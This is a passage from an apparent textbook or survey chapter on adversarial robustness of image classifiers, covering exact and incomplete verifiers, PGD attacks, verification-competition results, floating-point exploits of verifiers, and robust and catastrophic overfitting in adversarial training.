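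A gradient search can fail even on this network. In the left quarter of the square, where $x_1 < -|x_2|$, both units are off, so the score is constant and its gradient is zero. A search that starts there never moves. For any $r$ above 1.25, a search from one random starting point therefore misses the successful perturbations a quarter of the time.

The number of on-off patterns doubles with every unit that needs a switch. Tjeng and colleagues limit the number of switches by bounding units with interval arithmetic first, then computing slower, tighter bounds only for those whose state is still uncertain. One of their convolutional networks for MNIST digits has 48,064 ReLU units, but on average only 312 needed a switch. On a smaller network of 4,804 units, the solver settled over 95% of images without branching.

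An exact solver can take much longer on one network than on another with the same architecture. On the smaller network, it took 3.5 seconds per image after one kind of robust training, which left 121 units uncertain, and 136 seconds after another, which left 546 uncertain.

Even the shorter of these times is too long for training. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors to check 10,000 test images. At that rate, one pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 60 hours, and the solver would have to start over on each pass because the network changes after every training step. Adversarial training often uses hundreds of passes, which would take years. Researchers have therefore mostly used exact solvers to test networks they have already trained.

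### How much heuristic attacks miss

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues compared Carlini and Wagner's strong gradient-based attack with the exact solver Reluplex. Their network had about 20,000 weights, with 24 hidden units in each layer, and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. For each of ten images and each of its nine wrong labels, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced that label. The solver started from the attack's result and narrowed the distance by binary search.

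When distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel, 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network finished, and 81 finished on an adversarially trained version. In both groups, the exact solution was on average about 11.6% closer than the attack's. When distance was measured by the sum of all pixel changes, 64 searches finished on the adversarially trained network, and the exact solution was on average 6.3% closer.

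Individual gaps were often larger, at 30% or 40%. For one digit on the adversarially trained network, they ranged from 21% to 47% across the wrong labels. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest successful perturbation and towards a more distant one. A small initial step in the right direction fixed this, but random steps did little to help, so rerunning the attack from random points nearby is not a reliable remedy.

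Carlini and colleagues also used the solver to test adversarial training. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, training raised the average exact distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Training made these examples harder to find by moving them further away, so the improvement holds against any future attack on the same images.

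Tjeng and colleagues measured how many false certificates projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, would produce at a fixed radius, which distances don't directly show. They used the whole MNIST test set and limited the solver to 1,200 seconds per image. For the five network and radius combinations in the table, that was enough to determine whether each image had a successful perturbation. In the table, "certified" training lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last column, calculated from the others, covers images that the network classifies correctly but that have a successful perturbation.

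| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Error on clean images | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

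PGD understates the robust risk by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first row, which would rarely matter, and by almost ten points in the last. PGD usually succeeded when the nearest successful perturbation was well inside the allowed radius, and its success rate fell sharply when that perturbation was close to the edge. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many successful perturbations as possible near the edge, so that it would look robust under PGD without being robust.

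Marro and Lombardi made the largest of these comparisons, using 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each collection they trained nine small networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on each image, including one that only added random noise, and kept the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found. They then ran Tjeng and colleagues' solver, limiting the first attempt to 120 seconds and the main run to two hours.

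On average, the pooled attacks overestimated the distance to the decision boundary by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, or by 4.65% and 2.04% with faster settings. On CIFAR-10, the error was smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel value for about 98% of images. The overestimates were regular enough for Marro and Lombardi to correct. When they set the correction to overstate the true distance on 1% of images, the corrected estimates did so on 0.9% to 1.3% of held-out images in 35 of 36 settings, and on about 4% in the other.

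These figures exclude the images on which the solver did not finish, about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. The solver finished on only 56% of images for one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Nobody knows whether the attacks did equally well on the excluded images.

An attack with a small average error in distance can still miss many vulnerable images. If it overestimates every distance by 4%, it wrongly certifies each image whose true distance is between about 96% and 100% of the allowed radius. The number of images in that band can vary widely between networks. Marro and Lombardi's correction also assumes that future images and networks will resemble the ones they measured, but an adversary or a training procedure can make them differ.

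### Verifiers that can answer "unknown"

An exact solver is a complete verifier, because given enough time it always returns a proof of robustness or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier uses only quick bounds on the network's outputs and skips the exhaustive branching that would settle every case. If the bounds prove that the correct label scores highest under every allowed perturbation, it certifies the input, and otherwise it returns "unknown". Its certificates are as valid as an exact solver's, but it fails to certify some inputs on which the network is robust.

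In the two-unit example, interval arithmetic certifies the network for any $r$ below 0.625, and the linear relaxation for any $r$ below about 0.83. The true limit is 1.25. Between 0.83 and 1.25 the network is robust, but a verifier that uses only the relaxation returns "unknown". Tjeng and colleagues found gaps of similar size on small MNIST networks not trained for robustness, where the best distance that an incomplete verifier could certify was less than half the true distance.

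A complete verifier can also leave some inputs undecided if it has a time limit. For one MNIST network with 500 hidden units, Tjeng and colleagues could show only that the robust risk on the test set was between 14.36% and 30.81%, because the solver ran out of time on most of the images that account for the gap.

A heuristic attack can miss adversarial examples, and an incomplete verifier can fail to certify robust points, so running both gives a lower and an upper bound on the robust risk. But together they do not provide the oracle that CycleRobust needs. If the attack finds nothing and the verifier returns "unknown", the learner has neither a counterexample to learn from nor a certificate that would let it move on.

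### Training networks that are easy to certify

Certified training avoids this problem by using the verifier's bounds to calculate an upper bound on the highest loss in $U(x)$, then adjusting the parameters to reduce it. The trainer needs no attacks or counterexamples, and any success comes with a proof for the training examples.

Certified training favours networks that are easy to analyse. The network with certified training took 3.5 seconds per image to analyse, while the adversarially trained network of the same architecture took 136 seconds. However, the bounds used in certified training can be loose, so training may penalize a network for errors that cannot happen. This limits the network's flexibility and usually lowers its accuracy.

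Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) show the current state of the method in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One of the competition's test sets uses six convolutional networks that Kaulen trained with a recent form of certified training. Before the competition, Kaulen ran a leading verifier on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The standard CIFAR-10 network classified 83.54% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.04% when pixel values could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier certified 35.49%.

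A wider version of the first network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.37%, but the verifier certified only 60.28% of the images. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the standard one, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wider network and from 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard one. Because these ranges overlap, better verifiers would be needed to tell which network is more robust.

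### How large a network verifiers can handle

Thirteen verifiers took part in the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines fast linear bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

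The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the test sets. Time limits are averages per problem.

| Problem | Parameters in network | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16, large photographs | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
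| Networks with certified training | – | 360 s | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu problems show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first posed them, they took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve each problem in under two minutes.

The number of parameters does not reliably predict difficulty. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most units in a fixed state. The transformers are hard, even though they have only two or three layers and the adversary may change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, because their attention layers multiply computed values together and linear bounds approximate these products poorly. The success rates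 also depend on the choice of problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets and left out images that simple bounds could certify, so the share of all images that α,β-CROWN could settle is higher than the table suggests.

One test set, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems. NP-completeness means that some formulas are too hard for every known method, but random formulas of this size are not.

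Another test set, SoundnessBench, has 60 problems, some of which contain counterexamples that the designers made hard for gradient attacks to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries quick bounds, found no counterexamples in this set, whereas α,β-CROWN found them for 45 problems. These problems are artificial, but they show that an exact search can find counterexamples when PGD finds none.

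### False certificates from verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produces it, and verifiers are complicated programs. In the competition, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong answers and nnenum received 58, almost all on a set of small text classifiers with 128 hidden units each. These totals also include penalties for invalid or missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many certificates were false. Agate's 955 penalties, for example, came at least partly from a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

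The scoring rules can also let a false certificate pass. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for the next best tool, and no other tool found a counterexample. But the test set's designers had already removed nearly all images on which PGD could find one, and they warn that the test set may therefore not reveal faulty verifiers. So ACT's result could be either a real advance or an undetected error.

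Rounding can make a certificate false even when the program has no bugs. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An input very close to the decision boundary can therefore get one label in exact arithmetic and another on a real machine.

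*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct images that exploit floating-point errors to fool networks that a verifier has declared robust. An adversary who can also alter the network's weights or architecture can use the same kind of error to mislead CROWN, an incomplete verifier that α,β-CROWN builds on.

A verifier that allows for its own rounding errors can still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish bounding a network's output in exact arithmetic from bounding its output on the machine that runs it. They built networks that detect features of that machine, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network,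 so the result matters most when the developer has reason to distrust the network's supplier.

Developers could avoid the mismatch by modelling the deployed system's exact arithmetic, though Szász and colleagues argue that this takes much more computation. Developers could also use networks that calculate only with whole numbers and so don't have this kind of rounding error.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits on the input, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers required every input to satisfy the limits exactly. A tool still received its points if the network's output met the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, but that result did not count against a tool that had claimed a proof.

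Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to output a proof with every certificate, which a much simpler program could then check. This would catch bugs in the verifier's search, although some proofs may be too long to check quickly. A proof about exact arithmetic would also not account for rounding on the machine that runs the network.

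## Projected gradient descent in place of the oracle

Exact solvers are too slow to run inside a training loop, so adversarial training usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a point in $U(x)$, follows the gradient of the loss uphill and returns the point where it stops. Because this search is local, PGD can miss successful perturbations, as any heuristic attack can.

### How PGD works

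For perturbation sets in which each pixel value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, Mądry and colleagues used the update rule

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(z_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z L(\theta, z_t, y))\big).$$

The attack has four steps:

1. Pick a random starting point $z_0$ in $U(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the network's parameters $\theta$ fixed.
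3. Move every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
4. Apply the projection $\Pi$, which moves any pixel value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. Then return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

A random restart repeats the procedure from a new starting point. The attack succeeds if any run ends at a point the network misclassifies.

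The two-unit network from the previous section has the score $g = 2.5 - \max(x_1+x_2,0) - \max(x_1-x_2,0)$, and the attacker wants to make $g$ negative by changing each input by up to 1.5. With a step size of 0.5 and a start at $(0.2, 0.1)$, PGD moves to $(0.7, 0.1)$ and then $(1.2, 0.1)$. The next step reaches $(1.7, 0.1)$, and the projection moves it back to $(1.5, 0.1)$. The score falls from 2.1 to 1.1, then 0.1, then −0.5, so the attack succeeds. A start in the flat left quarter of the square still fails, but five random starts would all land there only 0.1% of the time.

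The step size has to be large enough for the search to reach the edge of $U(x)$ and small enough not to overshoot. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST digits ($\varepsilon = 0.3$) and 7 steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs ($\varepsilon = 8/255$). Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared several settings on CIFAR-10 in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. With 20 steps, training with a step size of $\varepsilon/2$ or $\varepsilon/4$ gave the most robust networks. With a step size of $\varepsilon/6$, raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference, since 12 steps in one direction cross the whole ball.

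Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes eight forward-backward passes per example instead of one. Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per example in each epoch, because later epochs draw new ones. Their trainer updated the network on whatever point PGD returned, even if the network labelled it correctly, whereas CycleRobust changes its predictor only after receiving a counterexample.

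### The case for PGD

A neural network's loss can have many local maxima within $U(x)$, and a gradient search might stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off, and the final values for each image were close together, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, so PGD was finding many different maxima of nearly the same height.

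From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no "first-order" attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, would find much higher maxima than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist but argued that first-order methods would rarely find them.

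Their trained networks were much harder to attack than earlier ones. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly. "Longer PGD" means 100 steps with 20 restarts for MNIST and 20 steps for CIFAR-10.

| Network | No attack | One-step attack | PGD as in training | Longer PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained with PGD | 98.8% | 95.6% | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
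| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The MNIST row also shows a limit of the conjecture. One 40-step run raised the network's error to 6.8%, but the longer attack raised it to 10.7%, so the single run missed more than a third of the errors that the longer attack found. This gap can arise even though final losses vary little between runs, because a small difference in loss can change whether an image near the boundary is misclassified.

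Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered images. In learning theory terms, this class of networks contained accurate predictors but apparently no useful robust ones. The larger MNIST network had learned a simple defence in its first layer, which used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of these set pixel values below some threshold to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. Building such features into a network by hand was not enough, because PGD still fooled it on every test image.

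Later networks did considerably better on CIFAR-10 at the same radius of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) cites a RobustBench score of 59.53% for a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with 500,000 additional unlabelled images. By early 2024, the best score was 70.69%, according to the revised version of *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023). That network still misclassified almost three in ten images under attack, with changes that a person would hardly notice.

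### Starting points that lead nowhere

Suppose PGD reaches a successful perturbation only from a share $p$ of the starting points in $U(x)$. Then $k$ independent random starts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 1%, 100 starts all fail with probability 37%, and reducing that probability to 5% takes about 300 starts. If $p$ is 0.01%, reducing it to 5% takes about 30,000.

The experiment with 100,000 starts puts an upper limit on $p$ for the images it covered. If more than about 0.003% of starting points had led to a much higher loss, at least one run would probably have found it. Most evaluations use far fewer restarts, as does training. If the network stayed the same, PGD with one start per pass would have a 13% chance of missing a perturbation with $p = 1\%$ in all 200 passes. But the network changes after every step, so a perturbation may appear late in training, when few starts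 remain.

Nobody knows $p$ for a large network. On the small MNIST networks for which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake had exact answers, PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the vulnerable images.

Checking whether the search has converged does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues proposed measuring convergence by

$$c(z) = \max_{z' \in U(x)} \langle z' - z, \nabla_z L(\theta,z,y)\rangle,$$

which is the largest further rise in loss that the gradient at $z$ predicts anywhere in $U(x)$. A value of zero means that, judging by the gradient, no move would help. On CIFAR-10, attacks with lower values of $c$ fooled the network more often, so the measure is useful for comparing attacks. But it only uses the gradient at one point. In the flat quarter of the two-unit network the gradient is zero, so $c$ is zero as well, and a search that never moved gets a perfect score.

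### When the highest loss is the wrong target

Even an attacker that always found the highest loss in $U(x)$ could miss a successful perturbation, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label. In the earlier example, a correctly classified point with probabilities of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of two others had a higher loss than a misclassified point with 0.45 for the correct label and 0.55 for another label.

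This can happen only for losses between $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. When a network classifies a point correctly, it gives the correct label a probability above $1/K$, so the cross-entropy is below $\ln K$. When it misclassifies a point, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$. Within this range, the loss does not determine whether the classification is correct. The range is empty for two labels, runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and extends to 6.91 for 1,000 classes. An attack on an undefended network can often push the loss far above the range. Adversarial training lowers the loss that attacks can reach, so the problem is likely to matter more for the networks that developers most want to test.

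Robey and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the margin

$$M_j(z) = f_j(z) - f_y(z),$$

where $f_j(z)$ is the network's score for label $j$ before it converts scores into probabilities. A positive margin for any wrong label $j$ means that the network misclassifies $z$. The highest margin over all wrong labels and all points in $U(x)$ is therefore positive exactly when a successful perturbation exists. In the example, the highest margin is −0.29 at the first point and 0.20 at the second, so the attacker now picks the right point. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong label and keeps the point with the highest margin. That takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and would take 999 with 1,000 classes.

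On one CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, accuracy was 46.74% under ten steps of PGD, 45.91% under forty steps and 43.64% under ten steps of BETA. Changing the objective exposed more errors than quadrupling the number of steps. The comparison slightly favors BETA, because its nine searches also give it nine chances to avoid a bad local maximum. On nine leading RobustBench models, BETA with 30 steps and one start came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, which runs four attacks for 100 steps with five restarts. An existing attack that also targets each wrong label did equally well with 30 steps, so the advantage is not specific to BETA.

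Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and the trainer should have different objectives. The trainer can safely use cross-entropy because, measured in base 2, it is at least 1 at every misclassified point. Its average is therefore an upper bound on the error rate, and lowering that bound limits the errors. But an attacker can raise the bound without causing any errors. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximize the margin while the trainer minimizes cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

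Correcting the objective did not make the trained networks clearly more robust. At its best point during training, a network trained with ten steps of BETA kept 44.32% accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The network trained with ten steps of PGD kept 44.36%. The theoretical guarantee also requires the attacker to find the highest margin, and a gradient search can miss it for the same reasons it can miss the highest loss.

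### What Danskin's theorem says about the training step

A perfect attacker still leaves the trainer with the problem of how to use its answer. Mądry and colleagues justified the usual training step with Danskin's theorem. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest loss in $U(x)$ for the parameters $\theta$, and let $Z^*$ be the set of points that reach it. If the loss is smooth enough, the theorem gives the rate at which $\phi$ changes when the parameters move in a direction $v$:

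$$\phi'(\theta; v) = \max_{z \in Z^*} \langle v, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, z, y)\rangle.$$

If a single point has the highest loss, the formula supports the usual step of training on that point alone. If several points tie, the formula takes the maximum over all of them, so a training step makes progress only if it lowers the loss at every tied point.

Mądry and colleagues overlooked this when they claimed in a corollary that the gradient at any one of the tied points gives a direction of descent. They correctly show that $\phi$ rises when the parameters move along that gradient, but then conclude that $\phi$ falls when the parameters move the opposite way, which does not follow if there are ties. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate, even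 though the attacker has found an exact maximizer.

An example with two parameters and two perturbations shows how this happens. Let the loss be $1 + a + 2b$ at the first perturbation and $1 + a - b$ at the second. Both parameters, $a$ and $b$, start at 0, so both losses start at 1. Their gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$. The table shows the effect of a step of size 0.1.

| Step against | New $(a, b)$ | First loss | Second loss | Worst loss |
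|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Second gradient | (−0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| One third of the first plus two thirds of the second | (−0.1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Following either gradient alone increases the worst-case loss, and a smaller step would only make the increase smaller. Combining the two gradients lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues base their remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method collects several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

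Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near ties cause the same trouble at ordinary step sizes. If the second loss started at 0.99 instead of 1, the first perturbation would be the only maximizer and Danskin's theorem would apply without qualification. A very small step against the first gradient would then help, but a step of 0.1 would still raise the worst loss to 1.09. The experiment with 100,000 starting points suggests that near ties are common, since it found many distant maxima with almost the same loss. This result makes PGD look like a reliable attacker, but it also makes it doubtful that a single perturbation from PGD is enough for the trainer.

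PGD often returns a point that is not a maximizer, and Danskin's theorem doesn't cover such points. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which the gradient at a non-optimal point is zero, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues responded by considering an attacker confined to a smaller region in which PGD's local maximum is the highest point. The training step then makes progress against this weaker attacker, but it may not reduce the loss at a higher maximum elsewhere in $U(x)$.

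Training against one PGD example at a time works better in practice than this theory suggests. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training still outperforms their method for networks with ReLU units and batch normalization (a standard way of rescaling values between layers), and that current theory cannot explain why.

### Convergence with an approximate attacker

Several theorems describe what training achieves when the attacker is only approximately right. Wang and colleagues assume that every attack ends at a point with $c(z) \le \delta$. Let $\Phi(\theta)$ be the average worst-case loss on the training data. After $T$ training steps of a suitable size, their bound is

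$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \Phi(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2\kappa^2\delta}{\mu}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise from training on small batches, $\Delta$ is the gap between the initial and the lowest possible value of $\Phi$, and $\beta$ bounds how quickly the gradient of $\Phi$ can change. The constant $\kappa$ bounds how much the parameter gradient can change when the input changes, and $\mu$ describes the curvature of the loss within $U(x)$. Training four times as long halves the first term. The second term comes from the attacker's error, and longer training doesn't reduce it.

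The second term depends on strong concavity, the assumption that the loss is dome-shaped within $U(x)$, with a curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere. A dome has only one peak, so ties cannot occur. It also has no flat regions away from the peak, so a point where the gradient indicates little further gain must be close to the peak. A point with $c(z) \le \delta$ lies within $\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$ of the true maximizer. The trainer's gradient is then wrong by at most $\kappa\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$, and squaring this gives the second term, apart from the factor of 2.

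The networks that Mądry and colleagues examined do not satisfy this assumption. PGD found many separate maxima around the same image, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for training spread over many machines, and describe strong concavity as necessary to keep the analysis tractable. They note that a penalty on the perturbation can make the assumption hold, but the attacker then solves a different problem from finding the worst point in $U(x)$.

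Even where the assumption holds, the bound guarantees only that the gradient of the worst-case loss becomes small on average. The loss itself may still be high. For example, a network that gives every image the same label could have a gradient of zero.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, obtain a stronger guarantee without strong concavity by giving the learner a much easier task. The learner starts with $N$ fixed classifiers and only chooses the probabilities with which to pick one at random for each input. The worst-case loss is a convex function of these probabilities, so gradient steps cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and the attacker's answers are accurate to within $\delta$, the best mixture found in $T$ steps has a worst-case training loss within

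$$2\delta + \frac{2M\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the lowest that any mixture can achieve. With ten classifiers, a loss between 0 and 1, and 100,000 steps, the second term is 0.02. But $\delta$ now measures the distance from a truly optimal attack. A gradient search gives no upper limit on that distance.

Experiments also show that a more accurate attacker does not always make for better training. When Wang and colleagues used a one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 passes and PGD for the rest, the final network was more robust than with PGD throughout. They then designed a schedule that gradually makes the attacks more accurate. With this schedule, the wide CIFAR-10 network reached 48.70% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 85.03% instead of 87.3%. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs,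 Zhang and colleagues found that one-step training took about a quarter of the time of PGD training. With changes of up to 2/255, the two methods produced networks with nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 37.18% and 37.46%. One-step training was less stable, and its accuracy on clean images was almost four percentage points lower.

### Robust overfitting

A network can also learn to withstand PGD on its training images and still fail against the same attack on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this happens routinely and named it robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, halfway through training. After that, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, but the test error rose to 51.4%.

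| Data | Allowed change per pixel | Lowest test error under PGD | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, photographed house numbers | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered test images is not a reliable warning sign. On CIFAR-10, the error on these images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. This problem is rare in ordinary deep learning, where developers usually train for as long as they can.

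The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the version of the network that did best on them. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this version had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set. Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES, a newer method that trades off clean and robust accuracy, had a reported error of 43.4%, which had seemed a large improvement on PGD training. Rice and colleagues matched that error with plain PGD training by stopping at the right time, and found that the error of TRADES rose to 50.6% when they let it run to the end.

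Penalties on large weights and standard ways of varying the training images did no better than early stopping. Larger networks had lower error, but the gap between the best and final versions remained. Adding 500,000 images with machine-generated labels and stopping early gave the only clear improvement, reducing the smaller network's error to 40.2%.

Researchers disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to the network memorizing labels that put all the probability on one class, even for images that don't justify such certainty. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to low-quality training images. Training on only the higher-quality half of the images almost eliminated the problem, whereas removing images at random did not.

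Robey and colleagues blame overfitting on the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error. Between the best and last versions of their PGD-trained network, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 46.74% to 39.90%. For the network trained with BETA, it fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. The difference was smaller under APGD, where the PGD-trained network lost 1.7 percentage points and the BETA-trained network lost 0.2. Changing the training images without changing the loss also removed most of the overfitting, so BETA's success does not show that the mismatch is the underlying cause.

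A better attacker would not necessarily fix robust overfitting. The attack is the same on training and test images, and it often succeeds on the test images. The network has failed to generalize, which can happen even with a perfect oracle, because there are classes that no proper learner can robustly learn. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains predictors on random subsets of the data and takes a vote among them. They suggest adapting it to adversarial training, since their proof that it generalizes treats RERM as a black box.

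Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand only the weak attack used in training. A stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting immediately, but developers need held-out data to detect robust overfitting.

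## Models that learn to defeat the attack used in training

Adversarial training lowers the error that its attack can find. A training step may do this by removing successful perturbations or by changing the network so that the attack no longer finds them, and the trainer can't tell which happened. Training against an attack can therefore raise the attack's miss rate.

An example with a single input number shows how this happens. The original input is 0, the adversary may change it by up to 1, and the network is correct wherever its score $g$ is positive. The attack computes the gradient at 0 and takes one full step to the edge of the allowed range. Against $g(z) = 0.5 - z$ it moves to 1, where the score is −0.5, and succeeds. Training could then produce either of these networks:

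$$g_1(z) = 1.5 - z, \qquad g_2(z) = |z - 0.6| - 0.1.$$

The one-step attack moves the input to 1 on both networks and fails, because the scores there are 0.5 and 0.3. The network $g_1$ is robust, but $g_2$ misclassifies every input between 0.5 and 0.7, and PGD with steps of 0.2 reaches one of them, 0.6, on its third step. A trainer that used only the one-step attack would accept either network.

### Catastrophic overfitting

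The one-step attack in this example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda:

$$z = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

FGSM is PGD with a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the unaltered input $x$. If the gradient is the same throughout the ball, FGSM finds the highest loss there. The more the gradient varies, the less useful its value at $x$ becomes. Developers like FGSM because training with it takes two forward-backward passes per example, compared with eight for seven-step PGD.

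The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack withstood that attack but failed completely against PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting and found that accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero, even on the training images.

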